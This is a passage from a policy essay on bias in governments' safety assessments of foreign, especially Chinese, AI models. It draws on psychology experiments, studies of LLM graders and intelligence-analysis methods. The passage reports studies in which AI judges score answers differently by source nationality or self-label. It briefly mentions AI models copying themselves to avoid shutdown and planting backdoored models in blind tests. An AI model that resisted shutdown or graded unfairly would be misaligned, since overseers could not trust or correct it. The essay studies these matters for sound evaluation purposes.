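How officials reason seems to depend on what they have to answer for. The Danish councillors expected to argue with an opponent, which gave them a reason to defend their position well. In an American study by Nyhan and Reifler, state legislators had a reason to be accurate, because they received letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and cost them votes. Fact-checkers then gave them fewer bad ratings. Older research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people think less carefully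 when they have to justify a view they have already committed to. If that holds for regulators, it is another reason for staff to record their views before the minister announces a verdict. The Pentagon's written case against Anthropic came after Hegseth's public announcement, and judging by this research, that order makes careful reasoning less likely.

### When unwelcome evidence persuades

Other experiments are more encouraging. The political scientist Nathan Lee presented American state and local policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some findings suited Republicans and others suited Democrats. The policymakers moved their views towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

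This is consistent with the Danish results, because the tasks were different. Lee's participants read a conclusion that experts had already drawn, while the Danish councillors had to draw their own from raw numbers. Politicians may be able to accept an unwelcome finding but be bad at discovering one for themselves. If so, a testing agency should give ministers the calculated result with a plain statement of what it means, rather than a table to interpret themselves.

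Kim tested several explanations for why people sometimes resist unwelcome facts. In his first experiment, 1,514 Americans read messages arguing that President Obama's health care law was raising or lowering costs, with either strong or weak evidence. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards unwelcome messages, and the distance between the parties' attitudes shrank by about 4 points on average. Weak evidence persuaded people less than strong evidence, but it did not make them more partisan. When Kim surveyed them again after 80 and 160 days, the effects had mostly faded, and those of welcome information had lasted no longer than those of unwelcome information.

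Bias appeared in his second experiment, which stirred up hostility in some participants. A civil message in favour of the law had no effect on Republicans who had first written about what they disliked in the Democratic Party, though it moved other Republicans by 6 points. On average, information presented in a hostile setting pushed the parties about 5 points further apart, while in the calm setting it brought them slightly closer. The insulting versions of the messages called politicians "idiotic" or "despicable" but offered the same facts as the civil ones.

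If officials respond as these volunteers did, the language around a test can affect how they read its results. A statement about "adversaries" released with a report on DeepSeek might make a sceptic less willing to accept the report and a supporter too willing, even if every number in it is right. However, the people in Kim's experiment were thinking about parties they had known all their lives, and they might feel less strongly about a foreign company.

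Evidence about unelected officials is relevant because regulators are mostly civil servants. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry, whose job is to advise on evidence impartially. They also read evidence in ways that favoured their existing political views. Discussing the problem with colleagues reduced the bias. Discussion would probably help less in an agency where everyone starts with the same suspicion, because researchers have found that talking only to people who agree can strengthen bias.

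### Are skilled people more biased?

The Danish table was adapted from a well-known American experiment. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave people a hard problem about cause and effect. When the data supposedly came from a study of a skin-rash treatment, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When the same data supposedly came from a study of a gun-control ban, answers became less accurate and divided along political lines. The most numerate people were more divided than the rest.

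That last result has not held up well. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 paper, lists five later studies that did not find the effect, including a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021. Preregistered means the researchers committed to their method and analysis before seeing the data. If the result were true, it would be worrying for any agency that relies on experts, since it implies that clever staff are better at explaining away evidence they dislike.

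Defenders of the effect have questioned whether all of these tests were fair. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, asks whether an early study by Ballarini and Sloman, which failed to reproduce the effect, was a convincing replication. Ballarini and Sloman were testing a way to reduce bias and reported the failure along the way. The question is reasonable, but it concerns one study and does not refute the later, larger replication. The project also has an interest in the answer, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

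The evidence that people misread figures with political labels is stronger than the evidence that skill makes them do it more. The Danish researchers found this misreading among both politicians and the public. For now, an agency has little reason to fear that its best statisticians are its most biased staff, but it can't assume that their skill protects them.

### A Chinese label on a chatbot

None of these experiments involved foreign companies, but Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) came closer in *The persuasive power of large language models*. In April 2026 they recruited 403 Americans who matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant read about a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, and then debated with it for three rounds. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national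 security or whether social media makes people stupid. Both chatbots were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view.

The chatbot changed people's minds, moving their average position from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's side. Its supposed nationality made no measurable difference, and the data ruled out all but a small one. Participants conceded points to the "Chinese" chatbot as often as to the "American" one, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted either the chatbot or its country. The researchers had excluded anyone who could not remember the chatbot's name and nationality, so the result was not simply due to people overlooking the label.

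The label did affect trust. Before the debate, people rated the Chinese chatbot lower on qualities such as honesty and concern for users, but the same on competence. That distinction is sensible if they knew only the company's country, and their lower trust did not stop them from judging the arguments on their merits.

The study provides some evidence that people don't automatically reject whatever comes from a rival country. We can infer less from it about how a regulator would treat Moonshot's evidence that K3 is safe, because the chatbot was always polite and neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a label might matter more when the speaker's country stands to gain from the argument. Extra caution would then be reasonable, as it is with any company that vouches for its own product.

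The result also casts doubt on a common safeguard, laws that require labels showing a chatbot's country of origin. If people are persuaded as easily by a chatbot they know to be Chinese, such labels would give them little protection against propaganda.

### AI graders that react to names

Testers can't read thousands of answers themselves, so they often have another AI model score them. Some of the evidence about DeepSeek depends on such scores. Several experiments show that a name can affect an AI grader's scores, even though the grader has no party or career to protect.

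Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from vaccines to the war in Ukraine. The models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, either with no source given or after being told that it came from a particular AI model or a person of a particular nationality. This produced 192,000 ratings.

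When no author was named, the models agreed with one another's statements more than 90% of the time on average. When the same statements were attributed to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, had the largest drop, about 6 points overall. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for xAI's Grok 2 and 3 for OpenAI's model.

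DeepSeek's explanations for its ratings suggest that this was not simple hostility to Chinese people. It rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2 treated an American author similarly, rating a proposal for universal public health care 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA" because the proposal did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models expect people to agree with their governments and give them lower ratings when they don't.

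A Chinese engineer who admits that her company's safeguards are weak, or who criticises Beijing's censorship, is a valuable source because she is speaking against her side's interest. A grader with this habit might give her statement a low score because it is not what they expect a Chinese engineer to say.

Endorsements have a similar effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate proposals for two shared digital platforms, one for customs and one for reporting cyberattacks, from 0 to 100. He changed only the name of the power that supported them. Scores were similar for American and European support and usually lower for Chinese support.

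| Model | US support, score only | Chinese support, score only | US support, with reasons | Chinese support, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

DeepSeek scored Chinese-backed and American-backed proposals alike until Chupilkin asked it for a short justification, after which it scored the Chinese-backed ones 13 points lower. The same request halved Gemini's penalty and made little difference to GPT-5 or Claude. Asking for reasons can change the verdict, as it did with the councillors, so an agency checking its grader for bias should test it with and without explanations.

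Some of this discount may be justified. A state that supports a shared system for reporting cyberattacks might hope to see the reports, and Claude penalized Chinese support much more for that proposal (27 points) than for the one on customs forms (8 points). Gemini's 27-point penalty on the customs proposal is harder to defend. Chupilkin objects that the models bring in a political judgment without being asked and without showing how much weight it has. Each combination of proposal and country had only ten runs, so the size of the penalties is less certain than their direction.

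An AI grader can also favour itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then score one another's choices. The models wrote no new text, so a grader could not recognise its own style. Self-preference disappeared when the graders did not know whose choice they were scoring and the researchers controlled for quality and each grader's strictness.

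The researchers then told the graders that a choice was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a 7-point scale compared with the "other" label. Scores averaged about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the "other" label, whichever model had made the choice. An American laboratory that uses its own model to compare itself with Zhipu could therefore gain an advantage by leaving the names on the answers.

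These findings bear on CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's trigger words, which also relied on an AI judge. If the judge could see the word "Tibet" and scored more harshly because of it, the judge's bias would account for some of the 8.2-point gap. A program can easily prevent this by removing the names and the description of the customer before the judge sees the code.

Newer models have since replaced the AI graders used in these tests, and the size of the effects will probably change with each version. An agency should test its own grader for this bias before relying on it. It can give the grader a sample of identical answers under American and Chinese names and report any difference with its results.

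### From surveys to regulators

A regulator's work differs from a survey in ways that should reduce bias. The councillors in the school experiment spent less than half a minute reading and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. A testing agency has months, and software calculates its percentages, so nobody at CAISI is likely to confuse 83% with 75%. People also sometimes answer surveys in a way that shows support for their side. Kim cites experiments in which paying participants for correct answers made their responses less partisan, which suggests that surveys exaggerate how partisan people's beliefs are.

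But regulators face pressures that these experiments left out. The councillors all received the same table, while an assessor also chooses the tests and decides which results to publish, so a report can mislead even people who read its figures correctly. Some mistakes also have worse consequences than others. Germany's BSI had more to fear from missing a Russian attack than from warning against a harmless product, and paying survey participants for accuracy does not recreate that difference.

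Secrecy probably makes biased reading worse. Discussion helped the development professionals, but only a few people can read a classified report, and they are likely to work for the same agency. Outsiders who might spot a mistake never see it. This is an inference from how discussion works, since no experiment described here tested it directly.

The job may matter more than the amount of time. Kahan and colleagues found that judges and lawyers were less biased than the public when they assessed legal questions, perhaps because their training and work require them to put their politics aside. Experienced politicians, whose profession rewards loyalty to a position, became more biased when they had to defend one. An agency's engineers are probably more like the judges, and a commerce secretary more like the politicians. That would fit what happened with DeepSeek in 2025, when the testers warned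 against claiming that any model was superior and the commerce secretary did so anyway.

The direction of these results is therefore more useful than their size. A regulator's answers may not shift by 35 points as Danish councillors' did, but its staff's expertise is no reason to assume they are immune. An agency could run the missing experiment at little cost by giving half its analysts a real test report on a Chinese model and the other half the same report with an American company's name on it, then comparing their ratings of the risk. As with the same-standard check, a difference would not prove a protectionist motive, but it would show how much the name affected the ratings.

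## Experiments on methods for reducing bias

Intelligence agencies usually try to reduce bias in their analysts' reasoning with structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures meant to make that reasoning explicit. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons, Congress required American agencies to use such techniques. In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, Niemoczynski (2025) calls analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) the most commonly used technique.

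### How ACH works

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised ACH to stop people from choosing a favourite explanation and then collecting evidence that fits it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence work, sets out eight steps:

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including evidence that ought to exist but is missing.
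3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the fewest conflicts is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or faked.
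7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Suppose a rival developer's model has weak safeguards, and an assessor considers three explanations: the company wants people to misuse the model, it is careless, or it did its best and failed. The table below gives the ACH marks and, in brackets, an invented probability of seeing the evidence if each explanation is true.

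| Evidence | Wants misuse | Careless | Did its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common jailbreaks work on the model | Fits (0.9) | Fits (0.9) | Fits (0.9) |
| The company delayed release to test the safeguards | Fits, as a show (0.4) | Conflicts (0.2) | Fits (0.6) |
| A jailbreak posted online months ago still works on its own service | Fits (0.8) | Fits (0.6) | Conflicts (0.1) |
| The company hired an outside laboratory to look for flaws | Fits, as a show (0.5) | Conflicts (0.2) | Fits (0.7) |
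| **Number of conflicts (ACH)** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule, from priors of 5%, 45% and 50%** | 20% | 27% | 53% |

ACH ranks the sinister explanation first because a company that wants misuse could fake any sign of good faith, so nothing in the table conflicts with that explanation. Bayes' rule ranks it last. Heuer advises analysts to keep deception on the list until they have disproved it, or at least searched for it systematically and found nothing. That is sensible advice about what to consider, but choosing the explanation with the fewest conflicts favors the one that is hardest to disprove, much as in Earl Warren's argument about sabotage.

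The results differ mainly because ACH ignores priors. If the assessor had thought all three explanations equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule would have given the sinister one 71%. ACH also ignores how well the evidence supports an explanation. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) illustrates this with a later version of the method, in which analysts score each item from −2 to 2 and add up only the negative scores. An explanation that fits four items very well and conflicts strongly with one gets −2, so it ranks below an explanation that fits almost nothing and conflicts mildly with one item, which gets −1.

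Small differences in marking can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five items conflict mildly with explanation A, for a total of −5, and that three items conflict more seriously with explanation B. An analyst who readily marks items −2 gives B a total of −6 and prefers A. An analyst who rarely uses −2 gives B a total of −3 and prefers B. The third might give B a total of −5, which ties with A.

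Heuer knew the count was crude, and he told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He advised those who disagreed with the table's result to add whatever factor they had left out. This might reveal a hidden assumption, but it also lets an analyst who wants a certain verdict keep adding rows until the table supports it. Heuer also suggested that analysts could replace the marks with the probability of each item of evidence if the explanation were true, which would supply everything required for Bayes' rule except the priors.

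### Trials of ACH

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half took a course in ACH and then had to use it, while the others took the course after the experiment. All of them read about a captured man from an imaginary region and estimated the chance that he belonged to each of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They had twelve clues, such as the share of each tribe that spoke a certain language. If the clues were independent, Bayes' rule gives the most likely tribe a probability of 46%.

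*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written notes of the same 50 people, so the two papers describe one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

| Measure | Analysts using ACH | Analysts using no set method |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
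| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between their ratings of the clues and the clues' real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well. The ACH group's larger error could be due to chance, but its neglect of population shares probably is not, since the method has no step for them. ACH made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but it didn't make their estimates more accurate.

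Most of the ACH group did not follow the method. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence that conflicted with each hypothesis, as they had been taught, while 19 also counted evidence in favour. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. The trial therefore tests ACH as newly trained analysts use it, not as it would work if they followed every step. Following the counting rule might not have helped them, given its faults.

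*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial with 24 participants in which Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. A 2019 experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the Iraq weapons case. ACH made no significant difference to confirmation bias or to the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.

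Critics of the tribe experiment could object that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. The graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely" and reports from two informants rated for reliability. The ACH group's judgments were no more consistent than the control group's. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly linked clues as separate evidence, especially when the link was easier to see.

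The table used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) may itself encourage people to count only supporting evidence. In an experiment published in 2024, 161 students and staff at a British university read the same evidence in different formats. Most of those who saw explanations in columns, as in ACH, chose the answer they would reach by counting only supporting evidence, while most of those who saw explanations in rows did not. The same researchers tested 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets and found that 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% on conflicting evidence. The bias that ACH is meant to reduce was therefore fairly uncommon, at least when people had no stake in the answer.

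Some research supports ACH. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker of the US Air Force found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal methods. In a 2017 review, Stephen Coulthart judged that ACH was effective and had credible evidence behind it, but Mandel and colleagues dispute this because the studies were small and often lacked a proper control group. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), a RAND Corporation report, Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed a limited sample of intelligence reports and found that the minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. That may be because more careful analysts choose the techniques, and Artner and colleagues called their work a pilot that could not settle the question.

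Defenders also say that real cases are too messy for a laboratory to imitate. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one. That doesn't quite follow, because a table may be most useful when the evidence is too scattered to remember, and their participants had all of it on a page or two. Mandel also took part in several of the unfavourable studies, so those studies are less independent than they look, though the 2019 trial with the Iraq scenario was someone else's work. Still, agencies that require ACH should have better evidence that it works.

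For a regulator, the more important limitation is that nobody in these trials had a reason to want the captive to belong to one tribe. ACH might help an official who had never considered an innocent explanation, because she would have to write one down, but it would do little to stop one who wants a ban and can mark every sign of good faith as pretense. The completed table would at least let a judge or journalist see which marks decided the result, and the Pentagon's four-page memo on Anthropic offered no comparable record.

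### Correcting and averaging estimates

Mandel and colleagues reduced the errors in the tribe experiment without retraining anyone. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, they subtracted five points from each. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three people.

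Much of the gain from averaging the analysts' estimates came from canceling extreme answers, since averaging random guesses reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' estimates also ranked the four tribes more accurately, which averaging random guesses did not do.

Averaging works on errors that differ from person to person, and a shared motive produces errors that don't. If every analyst leans the same way by b points and also varies individually by s points, the average of n analysts has an expected squared error of

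b² + s²/n

Suppose the staff of an agency all want a foreign model to look dangerous and overestimate its risk by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. One analyst would typically be wrong by √(400 + 225) = 25 points. The average of nine analysts' estimates would typically be wrong by √(400 + 25) ≈ 20.6 points, and the average of a thousand would still be wrong by about 20. An agency that wants to reduce this bias has to include people who don't share it, such as testers from a country without a competing company.

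### Considering the opposite, and training

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with two new instructions. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They asked others to consider, at every step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This removed most of the bias. Dhami and colleagues recommend this kind of instruction over ACH as a better-tested way to reduce confirmation bias.

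The same-standard check is a similar question about the developer's country instead of the result, and an assessor can use both. For the result, she can ask whether she would have accepted a test's methods as readily if it had found that DeepSeek's model refused nearly everything. This question helps people who haven't noticed their own bias, but an official who has already chosen a verdict can answer yes, since nobody can check what she would have thought. The wording also seems to matter, because the Danish councillors who had to write an argument for someone who disagreed with them became more biased.

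Training can have a lasting effect on some people. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had participants play a computer game that showed them their own biases, including confirmation bias, and let them practice avoiding them. One session reduced these biases by roughly a third immediately and by about a quarter two months later. A training video had a smaller effect.

In a later field test by Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues, 290 graduate students took similar training either before or after working on a business case, without knowing that the two were connected. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and students trained beforehand chose the worse option less often. This is better evidence than a quiz straight after a lesson, but the students had nothing to gain from choosing the worse option. The training might help CAISI's engineers to recheck welcome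 results as carefully as unwelcome ones, but it would not stop a minister from deliberately distorting an assessment.

### Organised disagreement

A 2023 review of three techniques found experimental support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the group's view, but none for ACH. The support for brainstorming depends on how people do it. Experiments since the 1980s have found that people who write down ideas alone and then pool them produce more ideas than the same number of people talking together. An agency could therefore ask each analyst to list possible reasons for a model's weak safeguards before the group meets.

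Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed improved a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate. A motivated group can listen politely to an objection it knows is only a role, and ignore it. But sincere critics from outside may have motives of their own, as many people said of Team B, the panel that reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet power in 1976.

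The psychologist Daniel Kahneman favoured adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree beforehand on how they will interpret the results. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In 2023 they reported that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off among an unhappy minority.

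Disputes about AI may be harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's typical estimate was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%, both close to their starting estimates. But they identified nearer-term events that would change their minds, such as evidence that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. An assessor and a developer could identify such events together even if neither expected to persuade the other.

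For a test of Moonshot's next model, CAISI and Moonshot could agree on the attacks, the comparison models and the meaning of each score, and a third institute could run the tests. This can work even if neither side is fair, because each has a reason to refuse a test that favours the other. It therefore suits cases of open rivalry, where the assessor has a protectionist motive to find risk and the developer wants to look safe. It suits domestic companies less well, because if the regulator and an American developer both want a reassuring result, they might agree on an easy test.

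Either side could also use the negotiations to delay the verdict. A regulator might set a deadline after which it runs its own test and publishes what each side proposed.

### Committing to the rules in advance

The best-known evidence for pre-commitment, which means fixing tests, comparators and thresholds before seeing any result, comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found that the treatment worked. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, 2 of 25 did. This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, since other things had changed too and doctors may have run out of easy discoveries, but it is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen the measure that made the treatment look effective.

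Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out promised measures or added new ones without saying so. An AI agency could give an auditor a sealed copy of its plan, or publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the plan. It would then publish the plan with the results and list every change. Some changes are legitimate, such as when a test breaks or a developer replaces the model halfway through.

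Pre-commitment can stop an official from unconsciously or deliberately choosing the worst of 14 results, or deciding afterwards that a low score is as alarming as a high one. CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4, but it published no danger threshold.

An agency can still write a biased plan before testing begins. Someone who wants to condemn Chinese models could commit to testing only for Chinese propaganda. The agency therefore has to list in the plan the domestic models that will take the same tests and what will follow if they do badly. For example, it might commit to barring any model from government email if more than 10% of hijacking attempts succeed. Before the test, officials don't know whether the rule will hurt a rival or a domestic company, so they have less reason to make it unfair. This protection is weaker if earlier tests have shown which models are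 easy to hijack.

### Hiding whose product it is

Blinding means keeping assessors from knowing whose product they are judging. To measure its effect in medicine, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled 21 trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the new treatment and others did not. The informed assessors exaggerated the benefit by an average of 36%, measured as an odds ratio. The two groups agreed about most patients, so disagreement over a few doubtful cases was enough to create the bias.

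Physicists often hide their results from themselves until they finish the analysis. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus. He had his machinist set the angle close to the intended value without telling him exactly what it was, and he measured it only when he had finished the rest of the analysis. Until then he couldn't calculate the ratio, so he couldn't stop checking for errors as soon as it matched the value he expected.

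Blinding is the strongest of these remedies for motivated reasoning, because a person can't favour a product she can't identify. It works on both honest staff and partisans, but only for the part of the job done blind. An official who chose the tests or decides whether to publish the results can still introduce bias.

### Blinding an AI test

An AI agency could ask an outside organisation to run the open-weight models on its own computers, connect to the closed models through their developers' services, and give testers access to them all as "Model A", "Model B" and so on. The organisation would reveal which model was which only after the testers had signed their scores. It could also enter one model twice under different letters to show how much scores vary for the same model.

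Several things could reveal a model's identity:

| What gives the model away | What the host or agency could do | What that would cost |
|---|---|---|
| It states its name or its maker | Remove names automatically | Very little |
| Its answers arrive at a typical speed | Delay all answers equally | Slower tests |
| It needs its maker's recommended settings | The host applies them | The host needs technical skill |
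| It has a recognisable writing style | Score whether the task succeeded, or reword the answers | Rewording may lose detail |
| It refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square | Give political questions to a separate team | That team isn't blind |

Style is the hardest thing to hide. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a program to recognise which of several leading chatbots had written a text, and it was right about 97% of the time. It still worked well after another model had reworded or translated the texts. Experienced human testers might not do as well, but they would probably recognise some models. They might also misidentify others, because a model trained on Claude's answers may write like Claude, and DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT when it was released.

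The agency can measure whether blinding worked by asking scorers to guess which model wrote each answer. With four models, random guessing would get about 10 out of 40 right. Twenty or more correct guesses would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so the agency should then report that the test wasn't really blind. It should also check whether scorers were harsher on answers they believed, correctly or not, came from a Chinese model.

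Style matters much less when a program checks the result, such as whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. Bias can still enter during preparation, because testers who want a model to do well may spend longer fixing its tools. Blind testers would have to give each model the same amount of help. Blinding helps most when a person or an AI grader judges how harmful or evasive an answer is.

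Tests on political questions can't really be blind, because the answers reveal which model wrote them. For these questions, asking every model about subjects awkward for each side, as the Waterloo researchers did, protects better against bias. Neutral hosting also leaves out the filters and data collection of DeepSeek's own app, which would need a separate test that nobody could blind.

Blind tests can also measure how good the testers are. In 2010 a few members of LIGO, which looks for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to its data. Their colleagues found it and prepared a paper before learning that it wasn't real. A host could likewise hide models with planted backdoors among the others to measure how often the agency finds them.

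### Keeping score of predictions

An agency can also ask its staff for predictions and check them later. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. Suppose an official privately thinks there is a 10% chance that investigators will link a serious attack to a certain Chinese model this year, but says 60% to support a ban. His expected score is 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.36, or 0.34. If he had said 10%, it would have been 0.09. Exaggeration costs him something even if nobody ever learns his motive.

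Mandel and colleagues cite evidence that scoring forecasts for accuracy is useful inside intelligence agencies. Analysts' forecasts tended to be too cautious, and researchers could improve them afterwards by moving them closer to 0% or 100%. American agencies also ran a secret prediction market, where analysts traded on questions like those in their normal work. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found the market's forecasts substantially more accurate than those analysts had made in the conventional way. Mandel later argued that it was too soon to be sure, partly because readers had to infer the conventional forecasts' probabilities from written reports.

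Scoring could discourage both protectionist and partisan exaggeration, but only if officials care about their scores, and a minister who will leave office next year may not. The method also needs questions whose answers can be checked. An agency can score a forecast that another country's institute will confirm the jailbreak rate it measured, but not a claim that Moonshot has hidden a function that no test can find. Someone outside the agency should help to choose the questions, because officials could otherwise score well by picking easy ones.

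Even several years of forecasts about a rare event provide little evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose Germany's BSI had said every March since 2022 that there was a 20% chance of a publicly known Russian attack through Kaspersky within a year, and a critic had said 2%. After four years without one, the BSI's average Brier score would be 0.04 and the critic's 0.0004. The critic's lower score would be better, but if the BSI were right, there would still be a 41% chance of four years without an attack.

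## Government assessments made under political pressure

The methods in the last section, such as blinding and scored predictions, help an agency whose leaders want an accurate answer. Governments have also assessed foreign threats while powerful people wanted a particular answer. Later inquiries and declassified files show how those assessments went wrong and which protections worked.

### Team B

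In the mid-1970s, members of the US president's intelligence advisory board thought the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused their request for a rival estimate in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Outside experts formed three panels with access to the CIA's secret data. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its members wrote that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a "more somber view" of the threat than the intelligence agencies held.

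Team B argued that the CIA counted weapons and assumed that Soviet generals thought about nuclear war as Americans did. In its view, Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It forecast that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. It also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, called this absence "difficult to understand", and suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. Earl Warren had reasoned the same way in 1942, when he treated the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that it was being planned.

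A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how fast Moscow would modernise its nuclear forces. The official figures were therefore already too high when Team B pushed for higher ones. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who wrote a history of these estimates for the CIA, concluded that nearly all of Team B's specific corrections were wrong and always made the threat look bigger.

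Pipes defended the exercise in *Commentary* in 1986, saying that its purpose was to present the case the CIA had neglected and that it concerned Soviet intentions more than the number of bombers. Warsaw Pact war plans that became public after the Cold War gave some support to his criticism of the CIA's assumptions, since they involved early and heavy use of nuclear weapons, but they don't show that Soviet leaders wanted a nuclear war. In 1995 researchers working for the Pentagon published interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, and concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

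The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1978 review criticised the choice of Team B's members, who all came from one side of the debate, and the leaks to newspapers. Experiments suggest that sincere critics improve a group's thinking more than people assigned to argue a side, and Team B's members were sincere. But anyone who knew how Bush's staff had chosen them could have predicted their verdict, so the verdict itself was almost no evidence, though their arguments still deserved an answer. A second panel of people who thought the CIA too alarmist would have made the exercise much fairer. An agency that asks critics of China to review its report on a Chinese model could likewise add a panel of people who think the agency too alarmist.

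### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Senators had asked for it before voting on war, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

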